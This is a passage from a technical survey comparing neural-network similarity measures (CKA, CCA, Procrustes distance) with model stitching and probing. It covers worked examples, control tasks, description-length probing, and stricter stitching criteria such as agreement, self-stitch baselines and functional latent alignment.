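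Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity index should not ignore every invertible linear map, because networks trained from different seeds develop similar large principal components (the directions in which their activations vary most) and gradient descent learns along high-variance directions first. They also prove that an index that ignores all such maps gives the same score to every representation with at least as many neurons as images, provided that the images' activations are linearly independent. The first block of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has 65,536 activations and the test set has 10,000 images, so CCA on the flattened activations would be uninformative there. Stitching avoids this problem because researchers fit the connector on some images and test it on others.

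A third index, the orthogonal Procrustes distance, is the squared distance that remains after rotating one set of activations as close as possible to the other. If each set is first scaled to unit norm, this distance lies between 0 and 2.

Stitching doesn't detect differences that its connector can undo. An unrestricted affine connector can undo any invertible linear map, and CCA is also invariant to these maps, but a 1×1 convolution can undo only some of them. Bansal and colleagues give the example of shuffling the positions in an image or a layer. The shuffle only reorders the activations, so CKA on the flattened activations stays the same, but it destroys the spatial layout that the receiver's later convolutions depend on.

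### Two worked disagreements

In the first example, CKA is low but stitching succeeds. One representation is a single number y, which is +1 for half the images and −1 for the rest, and y is also the label. The other consists of y and 99 more coordinates, all independent and with unit variance. Only one pair of neurons covaries across the two representations, so the numerator of CKA is 1. The first representation's covariance matrix has norm 1, and the second's is the 100 × 100 identity matrix, which has norm √100 = 10. CKA is therefore 1/(1 × 10) = 0.1.

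Stitching works perfectly in both directions if each receiver predicts the label from y. One connector discards the 99 extra coordinates, and the other fills them with zeros. Bansal and colleagues make the same argument with 1,000 useless random coordinates, and they consider the connector's ability to discard them an advantage of stitching.

In the second example, CKA is high but stitching fails. Let A = (10z, y) and B = (10z, w), where z, y and w are independent and have unit variance, and y is again the label. The covariance matrix of each representation has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, so its norm is √10,001. The only covariance between A and B is the 100 from the shared coordinate, so CKA is 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999. But neither z nor w carries any information about y, so if the receiver reads y, no connector of any kind from B can get the hybrid above 50% accuracy.

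The other indexes give different answers again:

| Pair | CKA | Mean CCA | PWCCA | Procrustes distance | Stitching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y and (y, 99 others) | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | Succeeds both ways |
| (10z, y) and (10z, w) | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.02 | Fails |

CCA appears to agree with stitching in the first row, but only because the smaller representation has a single coordinate, which the other one shares. If each representation had y and 99 private coordinates, then CKA, mean CCA and PWCCA would all be 0.01, and stitching would still succeed in both directions. In the second example, removing the factor of 10 would lower CKA to 0.5 without changing the stitching result.

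All these indexes summarise the activations as a whole, whereas a stitch's success depends only on what the receiver's late layers use to get the answer. The indexes and stitching must therefore disagree whenever the part those layers use accounts for only a small share of the variance.

This seems to be common in real networks. Csiszárik and colleagues limited connectors in a small convolutional network to 4, 8 or 16 independent directions. Connectors trained on task loss clearly beat those that kept the directions with the most variance. They conclude that the size of a principal component doesn't correspond directly to how much information it carries.

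### Disagreements between trained networks

Bansal and colleagues' clearest comparison uses two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with labels and one with SimCLR. CKA between them fell as low as 0.35, and was lower than between two networks that differed only in their seed. But the stitching penalty never exceeded 3% in either direction, about as low as for the networks that differed only in seed. Bansal and colleagues infer that the representations differ only in directions that don't matter for classification.

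Stitching and CKA disagreed more for networks trained on different amounts of data. CKA between a network trained on 5,000 images and one trained on 25,000 fell as low as 0, but the weaker network improved with the better network's early layers stitched in. CKA is symmetric, so it could measure how different the representations were but not which was better.

Bansal and colleagues write that CKA between networks that differ only in their seed varies and can be 0, even though such networks stitch well. They support the claim about CKA with earlier work by Nguyen and colleagues on the layers of very wide and deep networks.

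They prefer stitching largely because its results fit the intuition that good networks learn similar representations. But the comparison was meant to test that intuition, so we can't use it to decide which method is right. A low stitching penalty doesn't show whether the 99 extra coordinates in the worked example are noise or describe the background of a photograph, which would matter a great deal on unfamiliar images.

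Csiszárik and colleagues compared the receiver's own activations with the connector's output instead of the sender's raw activations. They initialized the connector with the least-squares fit and tracked the scores as it trained. CKA fell as the hybrid's predictions improved. The share of variance explained also fell, but this was inevitable because the least-squares fit had maximized it at the start. Mean CCA can't detect such a change because an invertible linear connector leaves it constant.

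They then stitched a network to itself, starting from a connector that changed nothing, and trained the connector to lower CKA while keeping the predictions right. CKA dropped below 0.7 with essentially no loss of accuracy, whereas ordinary stitches between different ResNet-20 networks had an average CKA of 0.92. A self-stitch can therefore have a lower CKA than a stitch between two separately trained networks.

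Csiszárik and colleagues also mention the opposite case, from continual learning, where a network learns several tasks in turn. Mirzadeh and colleagues observed that CKA stayed constant while accuracy on the earlier tasks dropped drastically.

### Finding the corresponding layer

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a test of similarity measures that doesn't use accuracy. If two networks have the same architecture and differ only in their seed, each layer of one should be most similar to the layer at the same position in the other. Balogh and Jelasity ran the test on all pairs among their ten ResNet-18 networks and among their ten small vision transformers. The table shows how often the matching layer scored highest on each measure.

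| Measure | ResNet-18 (8 blocks) | ViT-Ti (12 blocks) |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 96.11% | 34.81% |
| Stitching with direct matching | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Task-loss stitching | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Procrustes distance | 19.17% | 18.33% |
| PWCCA | 12.50% | 8.33% |
| Guessing | 12.50% | 8.33% |

On ResNet-18, CKA identifies the correct layer far more often than the other measures. On the transformers, it picks the wrong layer about two-thirds of the time, and task-loss stitching is hardly better than chance. PWCCA scores exactly at chance on both architectures, as it would if it always picked the same layer. Task-loss stitching does badly for much the same reason as it does within a single network, where several layers get nearly equal scores.

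The test favours the kind of similarity that CKA measures. A high score shows that the pattern of similarities between images changes with depth and that training reproduces this pattern across seeds. It doesn't show that the receiver's late layers depend on the pattern. In the second worked example, CKA would clearly match A with B, but the swap would still fail.

### Changing CKA without changing the network's behaviour

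Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that moving some of the points in a representation can lower CKA a great deal. Suppose X is centred, and a fraction ρ of its points stays in place while the rest move a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between X and the altered copy approaches

[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × (‖m‖² / E‖x‖²) × √d

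Here m is the mean of the points that stay, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the points, and d = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² is the effective number of dimensions, where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component.

In the representation with 100 coordinates from the first worked example, suppose the images with y = −1 stay in place and those with y = +1 move along one of the 99 coordinates unrelated to the label. Half the points stay, so the first factor is 1. Their mean has length 1, the average squared length is 100, and d is 100, so the limit of CKA is 1 × (1/100) × 10 = 0.1. CKA has already fallen to 0.44 at a distance of 10. A classifier that uses only y gives the same outputs throughout, and an affine connector could reverse the move exactly.

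The limit equals the CKA of the first worked example because the altered copy behaves like the single number y once the move is large enough. Almost all the variance in the copy then comes from whether a point moved.

Davari and colleagues found the same effect in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They took the activations of 10,000 training images at the last layer before the output and shifted those of one class in a direction that crossed no class boundary. CKA between the original and shifted activations fell to about 0, although a single linear classifier still classified both versions with over 90% accuracy. Shifting the activations of just one image far enough also lowered CKA drastically.

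Next they retrained the whole network to produce a chosen pattern of CKA scores between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. Accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.5% after they made all the layers look alike by CKA, and 85.4% after they made them all look different. Another version, whose grid of scores formed a Christmas tree, had an accuracy of 85.5%. In the version whose layers all looked alike, the training had moved a group of images from one class far away from the rest, although they had not specified how to change the scores.

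CKA can also be high when the learned features are quite different. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on random labels and an untrained one. The first network's early layers had relatively high CKA with those of the other two, but the three networks' convolution filters looked very different, and linear probes confirmed that their features were not equally useful. The CKA was probably high because images with similar pixels produce similar activations in almost any early layer. CKA therefore gives weaker support to the low stitching penalties that Bansal and colleagues found for untrained senders at early cuts, since both measures may reflect how much image information the early layers preserve.

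Outliers may also explain some of the low CKA scores between seeds. Davari and colleagues cite a later finding by Nguyen and colleagues that a few dominant images cause the high CKA between late layers of the same very large network. If the dominant images vary from seed to seed, CKA between two networks could be low even when both networks treat nearly every image the same way.

Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to discredit CKA, because many applications may never involve such transformations. They advise caution mainly when nobody knows or controls how a network was trained. In most of their experiments they altered the activations on purpose, so the results show what can happen to CKA but not how often.

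### Testing the indexes against probe accuracy

Ding and colleagues wanted to test similarity indices without relying on intuition about which networks are alike. They checked whether an index responds to changes that affect what a representation can do (sensitivity) and stays stable under changes that don't (specificity).

They first tested sensitivity by deleting the principal components of BERT's last layer one by one, starting with the smallest, and measuring how well a linear probe could tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted a deletion as detectable once the damaged representation was further from the original, as measured by the index, than the representation of a network trained from another seed. CKA reached this point only after they had deleted 97% of the components, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%. The Procrustes distance reached it at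 about 85%, with the probe at 70%, and PWCCA at about 55%, with the probe at 75%.

PWCCA failed the specificity test. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT networks from different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. CKA did better, distinguishing a layer's counterpart in another network from layers three places away.

Ding and colleagues then turned both tests into a score. They chose the representation with the highest probe accuracy as a reference. For each of the others, they recorded its difference in accuracy from the reference and its distance from the reference under the index, then calculated the rank correlation between the two. On the sentiment task, CKA had the highest score (0.91, against 0.83 for PWCCA) when the representations differed in depth and seed, and the lowest (0.75, against 0.87 for PWCCA) when they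 differed in seed and deleted components. The Procrustes distance came close to the highest score both times, and they recommended it.

Balogh and Jelasity repeated these tests on image classifiers. They also included the accuracy of hybrids whose connectors they fitted by direct matching. The table gives the rank correlations for two of their three datasets.

| What varied | Networks | CKA | PWCCA | Procrustes | Direct matching |
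|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted components | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Deleted components | CIFAR-10, ViT-Ti | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Deleted components | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Deleted components | ImageNet, ViT-Ti | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Depth and seed | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Depth and seed | CIFAR-10, ViT-Ti | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
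| Depth and seed | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Depth and seed | ImageNet, ViT-Ti | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

CKA was also weak in the tests with deleted components, most clearly for the transformers, though it still scored 0.90 for the ImageNet ResNets. The results don't support the case for the Procrustes distance, because its correlation in the test of depth and seed was not statistically significant on transformers trained to read house numbers, the third dataset. Direct matching did well in every row, and Balogh and Jelasity recommend it as a measure of similarity. They didn't include task-loss stitching in these tests, so the results don't show whether it would have done better or worse than CKA.

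The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* also finds that no index is clearly best. It describes an experiment that deleted neurons from ImageNet networks to change their behaviour. CKA and the Procrustes distance tracked the change better than CCA did. In another set of tests, no measure consistently outperformed the others.

Probe accuracy is a limited standard because it treats two representations as functionally equal whenever their probes are equally accurate. If probes on the song and plumage networks were equally accurate, these tests would penalise an index for rating the networks as different. An index can therefore score well on these tests even if it barely reflects which cues the networks use.

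Another of Ding and colleagues' benchmarks, which is closer to the question of cues, used 100 BERT models with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning seeds on a reasoning task. The models did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to nearly 60% on sentences designed to defeat a shortcut based on shared words. Distances between the models, computed only from ordinary sentences, correlated with these differences in accuracy at 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. Similarity indexes can therefore detect some differences that don't show up in accuracy on ordinary sentences. When the models also differed in their pretraining seeds, no index correlated above 0.25 with accuracy on either of two other difficult sets of sentences.

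### What to infer from a disagreement

When a stitch succeeds and CKA is low, the sender's activations contain class information that the receiver can use after an affine map, but the two layers arrange the images differently in directions that account for much of the variance. Those directions may contain noise, a few outliers or a different cue, and CKA can't distinguish between them. Bansal and colleagues' conclusion that such differences are superficial therefore needs separate evidence, such as the two networks' behaviour on images where the possible cues conflict. A low CKA doesn't prove that the stitch is misleading either, since harmless changes can make CKA arbitrarily low.

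When CKA is high but a stitch fails, the connector is the first thing to check. If the stitch still fails after several restarts and with a less restricted connector, the receiver needs something that the sender lacks or holds in a form the connector can't convert. High CKA does not cast doubt on that failure, because the missing part may account for very little of the variance. Balogh and Jelasity reject task-loss stitching as a measure of similarity but still consider it suitable for showing a lack of functional similarity.

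Agreement between stitching and CKA is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both can indicate that two networks are similar when they rely on different cues. Suppose one network classifies images by background colour and another by digit shape, and both show complete neural collapse. On digits whose background colour matches the label, their last-layer activations differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, so CKA is exactly 1 and the stitch succeeds. On digits with randomly chosen background colours, the first network groups the images by colour and the second by shape. CKA falls to about 0, and the colour network can no longer supply the digit to the shape network's classifier.

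The choice of images can therefore matter more than the choice between CKA and stitching. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* calculates both scores on altered images that the sender represents the same way as the original test images. The two scores could still differ considerably on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

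## Connectors as probes, and the control-task test

Stitching resembles linear probing in that a researcher freezes a network, trains a small map on its activations to predict labels, and treats high accuracy as evidence about those activations. Smith and colleagues' phrase "a complex but fixed probe" extends the comparison by counting the receiver's late layers as part of the probe. If stitching is a form of probing, the objections language researchers have raised against probes since 2019 may apply to it too.

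### What the receiver adds to a linear probe

Bansal and colleagues gave two reasons for preferring stitching to linear probes. Early layers have low linear separability, so a linear probe on an early layer of a good network usually scores much worse than one on a late layer of a poor network. Stitching avoids this problem because the receiver's late layers process the representation further. Probe accuracy also doesn't measure whether two networks are compatible, whereas a stitching penalty of 3% means that the receiver's accuracy drops by three percentage points when the sender's layers are swapped in.

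Their argument about early layers is only an objection to comparing probes at different depths, since one can still compare two networks with probes at the same depth. It also has a drawback, because the more the late layers compute, the less an accurate hybrid shows about the sender, which is why untrained senders can succeed at early cuts.

The number of trainable weights is a poor guide to how much a connector or a probe can do without help from the representation. Just before the final classifier, a 1×1 connector between two layers with 512 channels each has 512 × 512 + 512 = 262,656 weights, while a linear probe from 512 features to ten classes has 5,130. But the hybrid there is only a linear classifier of the sender's activations, as it was at the birdsong network's last cut, so the connector's extra 257,526 weights don't let it compute anything a linear probe couldn't. At an early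 cut with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid, the connector has only 4,160 weights, while a linear probe on all 65,536 activations has 655,370. But the connector's output then passes through nearly all of the receiving network, so the connector can do more than its weight count suggests.

### Random labels for every word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring a probe's capacity directly. They asked whether a probe that predicts parts of speech from a language model's activations succeeds because the representation encodes grammar or because the probe has "just learned the task."

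They tested probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model, using English text with 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word type (each distinct word in the vocabulary) and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. For example, "dog" might be labelled an adverb in every sentence. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Words keep their random tags in the test sentences, so a probe that has memorised them also does well there.

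Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes are about equally accurate on parts of speech, but they differ by almost 29 points in how well they memorise random tags. The probe with the large hidden layer gains only 0.1 points over the linear probe on the real task, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that its extra capacity may explain even that gain. Dropout, the most common way to regularise such probes, didn't reliably make them more selective. Smaller hidden layers and weight decay could, as could using fewer training sentences on the part-of-speech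 task.

Measuring selectivity also changed how the layers compared. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second and 96.3% on an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's word vectors. The second layer was only 0.3 points more accurate than the untrained network, but its selectivity was much higher, at 31.4 compared with 20.6. Hewitt and Liang argue that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there must rely more on what the model has learned about grammar.

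The control task only measures how well a probe can memorise labels word by word, so a probe that used some other shortcut could still be highly selective. The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore goes too far when it takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the choice between a representation that encodes grammar and a probe that learns it. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a representation R and a label T. Any probe q gives a lower bound:

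I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

where H_q(T | R) is the probe's average log loss. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so they recommend using the best one available, however complex.

They then show that if BERT gives every word in every sentence a unique activation, its activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore reveal something about the language but nothing about BERT. They tested eleven languages, and in only five did powerful probes find more information about parts of speech in BERT than in fastText word vectors, which ignore context. They conclude that research should turn to how easily information can be extracted.

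They also object to control tasks. A control task gives each word the same tag everywhere, even a word like "love" that can be a noun or a verb, so the best solution is a lookup table that assigns the most common tag to unknown words. Selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on random labels comes from the probe alone. Its probe, which obtains tags by prompting a language model, scored 74.48% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, and therefore the worst by that measure, which contradicted the paper's other results. Stitching has the same problem, because the frozen receiver contributes to every score, including the score on a control task.

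Pimentel and colleagues' advice, applied to stitching, would be to use the most powerful connector available. The hybrid's performance would then measure how much label information the sender has, but the unprocessed image has at least as much. Stitching is supposed to test something closer to how easily that information can be extracted.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured ease of extraction as the number of bits it takes to communicate the labels to someone who already has the representations. In one version, the labels go out in blocks. Each of the n₁ labels in the first block costs log₂ K bits for K classes. After each block, both sides train the same probe on all the labels so far and use its predictions to compress the next block:

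L = n₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(y | z)

The sum runs over the later labels, and p(y | z) is the probability the current probe assigns to the correct label y for the representation z.

Suppose someone uses this method on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels, with connectors in place of probes and blocks of 500, 4,500 and 45,000. Two senders both reach a loss of 0.1 bits per label after 5,000 training images. After only 500, the loss is 0.5 bits with one sender and 2 bits with the other. The totals are:

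- 1,661 + 2,250 + 4,500 = 8,411 bits
- 1,661 + 9,000 + 4,500 = 15,161 bits

Without any representation, the labels would take 166,096 bits to encode. The final accuracy could be the same for both senders, but the second connector needed more labels to reach it. Description length would therefore be a useful addition to the stitching penalty, but it wouldn't reveal a difference in cues. Tight noise clusters should give a very short description, since a few labelled samples are enough to locate each one.

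### Two controls for a stitch

Hewitt and Liang's idea suggests two controls for stitching, one that reorders the classes and one that gives every image a random label.

For the permutation control, the researcher reorders the class labels at random so that every class gets a different label, trains a new connector on the new labels, and tests the hybrid on new images with the same relabelling. Averaging over several reorderings gives

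permutation selectivity = accuracy with true labels − average accuracy with reordered labels

Ten classes allow 1,334,961 such reorderings, and the shifted-label experiments used nine of them.

If accuracy is about the same with reordered labels, the connector can attach the sender's classes to the receiver's outputs in any order. Success with the true labels is then no evidence that the two networks organise the classes alike. The control result doesn't show that they differ either, because a digit classifier stitched to itself at a late cut also scores about the same with reordered labels.

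If accuracy is much lower with reordered labels, something about the two layers makes the true pairing easier to learn. The layers may share detail, such as the strokes of digits, or only the similarities between classes. For example, cats could lie close to dogs in both networks even if one network relies on shape and the other on texture. Passing the control is therefore evidence that the layers correspond in some way, but not necessarily that the networks rely on the same cue.

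A linear probe has no equivalent of this control, because reordering the labels only reorders the rows of the probe's matrix and leaves the best possible accuracy unchanged. The control can distinguish between stitches only because the receiver's late layers are fixed. Just before the final classifier, where the hybrid is effectively a linear probe, even two networks with identical representations would fail the control.

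The random-label control gives each training image its own random label. No rule connects the images to the labels, so with ten classes, accuracy on new images will be about 10% regardless of the networks. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) used a similar control for probes, shuffling the targets ten times and averaging the scores. Such a control measures only chance performance on new examples, so we need accuracy on the training images to learn what the connector can memorise.

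High training accuracy would show that the connector and the receiver can together memorise individual images. This would make any claim based on training images worthless, but memorisation couldn't explain a high score on new images with true labels. Training accuracy near 10% would suggest that they can't memorise individual images. They must then have learned the true labels from patterns that images of the same class share in the sender's activations, though those patterns could come from any cue.

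At the last cut of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the hybrid is bound to pass the random-label control, because a linear classifier on 512 features can't fit 50,000 random labels. It is also bound to fail the permutation control, because even a connector far too weak to memorise images can attach any cluster to any output. At a cut between two 512-channel blocks, the connector's weights could store far more than the 166,096 bits needed to record the random labels, so only an experiment can show how much it memorises.

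Hewitt and Liang gave each word the same random label wherever it occurred, so that their probes could learn the control task and apply it to new text. In a stitching experiment, narrow classes could replace words. A researcher could randomly assign CIFAR-100's 100 narrow classes to 20 groups of five and train the connector on these groups instead of the 20 real broad classes. If the hybrid did equally well on the random groups, the connector could be memorising a group for each narrow class, and success on the real groups would be weak evidence that the networks organise the classes alike.

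A control can also target one particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which of a language model's internal states would lead to a correct answer when transplanted. States from early in the model's reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. The control shuffled labels only among states at the same position, so knowing the position remained just as useful. All 50 probes in the paper's main comparison did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

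The same method could test whether a stitched hybrid relies on colour. Suppose the background colour matches the digit in 90% of images, and a researcher shuffles the digit labels among images with the same background. A hybrid that uses only colour would score about 90% with or without the shuffle. A hybrid that uses the strokes could approach 99% on the real labels but would stay at about 90% on the shuffled labels. Unlike the permutation control, this test would show whether the hybrid uses something other than colour.

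### Information that a network carries but does not use

Even a highly selective probe shows only that a property can be extracted from a representation. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander and colleagues (2021) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as verb tense didn't help with the task. Probes could still recover the property from the models' representations.

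In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar and colleagues (2021) tested more directly whether a language model uses a property. They removed the property from the model's activations by projecting out the directions that linear probes used to find it, then measured how much the model's predictions changed. They found that a probe's accuracy at decoding a property was a poor guide to how much the model relied on it.

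A stitch can't show what the sender uses, because stitching discards the sender's late layers. The colour network, for example, may supply information about strokes that its own late layers would not have used. The hybrid tests only what the receiver's late layers use.

An ordinary probe starts from random weights and learns the task from labels, whereas the receiver's late layers have already learned to process particular activations for a particular task, and they stay fixed. An accurate hybrid therefore shows that layers trained on one network's activations can get the right answers from another's, which a probe can't show. How much we can infer from this about the sender depends on how selective those layers are, and they also accept noise clusters and activations that they would never receive in normal use.

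One could combine a stitch with Elazar and colleagues' method. In the coloured-digit experiments, a researcher would first use randomly coloured digits to find the directions in the sender's activations that predict colour, because on matched images the same directions would also predict the digit. The researcher would then remove those directions and rerun both the intact sender and the hybrid on matched images, without retraining the connector. If the sender failed and the hybrid still worked, the hybrid would be relying on information that the sender carries but doesn't use. If both failed, the hybrid would probably depend on colour too. This method removes only the colour information that a linear map can find, so late layers might still recover some of the colour nonlinearly.

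### What a more powerful connector would do

Hewitt and Liang's table raises the question of what happens when the trained map has no limits. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) answers it for causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher trains an alignment map that rewrites a layer's activations so that one part stands for a variable in the algorithm. The researcher then replaces that part with its value from another input, undoes the rewriting and runs the remaining layers. The swap counts as a success if the output changes as the algorithm predicts. DAS, the method behind some of the misleading patches in language models, uses a linear map.

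Sutter and colleagues prove that, under a few assumptions, an unrestricted map can align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves the task. The most important assumptions are that each layer keeps different inputs distinct and that, for every possible output, each layer has some activation that leads to it. Roughly, the map can then identify the inputs involved, compute the algorithm's output, and produce an activation that leads the network to the same output.

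They also trained such maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the algorithm's variable recorded the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached 100% success on untrained models of every size. In the largest model, a non-linear map with eight layers was almost perfect throughout the model's training, although the model did not begin to learn the task until around step 3,000. Non-linear maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training advanced. Linear maps came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained, and their success roughly followed the model's accuracy.

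Stitching with an unlimited connector would be meaningless for much the same reason. Lenc and Vedaldi noticed that such a connector could recover the image from any sender that keeps different images distinct. It could then supply an activation that the receiver assigns to the right class, so the stitch would succeed even with an untrained sender.

These results support keeping the connector simple. In the largest model, the simpler maps, both linear and non-linear, worked better after the model was trained, while the most complex map worked almost perfectly even before training. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify the intuition that linear maps are the right choice. Their linear maps also sometimes succeeded more often than the model itself was right, so these maps may also have learned part of the task.

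Even a linear connector can map colour patches or noise clusters to the representations the receiver needs, so a successful linear stitch doesn't guarantee that the networks have anything relevant in common. It can be evidence of this only if the task is too hard for a linear connector to succeed with a sender that has learned nothing relevant.

Sutter and colleagues also found that an alignment map trained with one set of names did badly on sentences with new names, and they argue that such tests should be central to causal abstraction. For stitching, one could take two networks trained on all 100 classes of CIFAR-100, train the connector on 80 of them and test it on the other 20. A connector between random clusters would fail, because the positions of 80 clusters don't indicate where it should send the rest. Success would show that the connector had learned a correspondence that extends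 beyond its own training classes. Failure would be harder to interpret, at least near the output. If both networks have fully collapsed, the 80 class means don't determine where the other 20 should go, so the connector could fail even between two identical networks.

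## Criteria for a successful stitch beyond task accuracy

Control tasks use changed labels to measure how much the connector can do by itself. Researchers have also proposed stricter definitions of success, listed here roughly from most lenient to strictest, though a stitch can fail a lenient criterion and pass a stricter one.

### Agreement on each input

Accuracy compares the hybrid's answers with the labels. One can instead compare them with the intact receiver's answers, image by image. Athanasiadis and colleagues use a graded measure called agreement probability. If g and h are the class probabilities that the receiver and the hybrid give for an image, then

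agreement = g·h / max(g·g, h·h)

The numerator is the probability that two answers drawn at random, one from each list, are the same. The denominator makes identical lists score 1. If the receiver gives 90% cat and 10% dog, and the hybrid gives 60% cat and 40% dog, the agreement is 0.58 / 0.82, or about 0.71, even though both give cat the higher probability.

They average this over the test images and plot it against the depth of the cut. Agreement with the original receiver is 100% when none of its layers are replaced, and some lower value Q when all of them are, since the result is then the intact sender. For similar networks, they expect a smooth path from 100% to Q.

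This criterion excludes the self-stitch with shifted labels, as well as hybrids that match the receiver's accuracy but make different mistakes. It requires only one extra run of the receiver over the test images. But it doesn't exclude networks that use different cues. In the coloured-digit experiments, the hybrid of the colour network and the digit network was right on 99.9% of matched images, and the intact digit network was right on 97.8%. The hybrid and the intact digit network must therefore have agreed on at least 97.7% of these images.

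### A self-stitching baseline

A connector trained on the task can improve a network even when no second network is involved. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* measures this effect by inserting the same type of connector into the sender alone and the receiver alone, at the same depth and with the same training. Its main pair is DINOv2, trained on images only, and SigLIP2, trained on images paired with text. Both are 24-layer transformers. The connector is more powerful than usual and applies two linear maps, with a ReLU between them, to each token separately.

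The table shows accuracy on fMoW, a collection of satellite images.

| Connector after layer | DINOv2 to itself | SigLIP2 to itself | DINOv2 into SigLIP2 | SigLIP2 into DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 41.5% | 50.5% | 59.8% | 53.8% |
| 14 | 59.7% | 62.0% | 68.0% | 69.6% |
| 22 | 69.9% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 72.2% |

The paper also reports results for photographs of species and of aircraft. Across the three datasets, the hybrids beat both self-stitches in 16 of 18 comparisons. The paper concludes that the connector's added capacity can't explain the gains and that the two models have complementary strengths.

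The comparison at layer 6 is less convincing. Linear probes on the intact models scored 46.7% for DINOv2 and 53.5% for SigLIP2, so stitching either model to itself made it worse. A connector that copied its input would have avoided the loss, so training probably missed a better solution. Part of the hybrids' lead at this depth may therefore come from connectors that happened to train better.

Beating both self-stitches is also odd evidence of similarity. If the sender's representation contains useful information that the receiver's own early layers can't provide, the two representations differ in a way that matters for the task. A stitch between equivalent representations would more likely match the self-stitch.

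The baseline requires two extra connectors per cut. It excludes hybrids that succeed only because the connector learned the task, but networks that rely on different cues can still pass. The colour network passed with 99.9%, compared with 99.5% for the digit network stitched to itself.

### Matching activations at the cut and beyond

Direct matching excludes most stitches between distant layers, and its accurate hybrids rarely trigger detectors for unusual activations. It can also be fitted with little data; Balogh and Jelasity used only 100 images for each connector. Athanasiadis and colleagues found that using so few images understates how well direct matching can do. They made the comparison with other methods fairer by using the whole training set and updating the batch normalisation statistics.

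Direct matching penalises differences that don't affect the receiver's output. In the XOR example, it produces (½, ½) for every input instead of (s, 0), which always leads to the right answer but doesn't always match the receiver's own activations.

Representations that match closely at the cut can also diverge in later layers. When *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* used direct matching on DINOv2 and SigLIP2, the average distance at the cut was on the order of 0.001, but the distance at the last layer was much larger, especially for early cuts.

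Functional latent alignment (FuLA), which Athanasiadis and colleagues proposed, therefore compares activations at the cut and at every chosen layer after it, up to the last one before the classifier. If B_l(x) is the receiver's activation at layer l and F_l(x) is the hybrid's, the loss is the average over images of

Σ c_l ‖F_l(x) − B_l(x)‖ / ‖B_l(x)‖

The weights c_l add up to 1 and are equal by default. Dividing by the size of the receiver's activation stops layers with large activations from dominating the loss. The loss uses no labels and leaves out the receiver's final output, so that the connector can't exploit quirks of the decision boundary.

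The XOR example shows how this changes the choice of connector. Let the late layers compute x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which equals XOR for bits and also accepts fractions, and calculate each relative error over all four inputs together:

| Connector's output | Error at the cut | Error at the next layer | FuLA loss | Hybrid's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (½, ½) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 50% |
| (s, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 100% |

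Direct matching favors the first connector, while FuLA favors the second. So FuLA does not penalize a mismatch at the cut if the receiver's later layers remove it. This also explains why distant layers can still pass, as they did in tests by Athanasiadis and colleagues.

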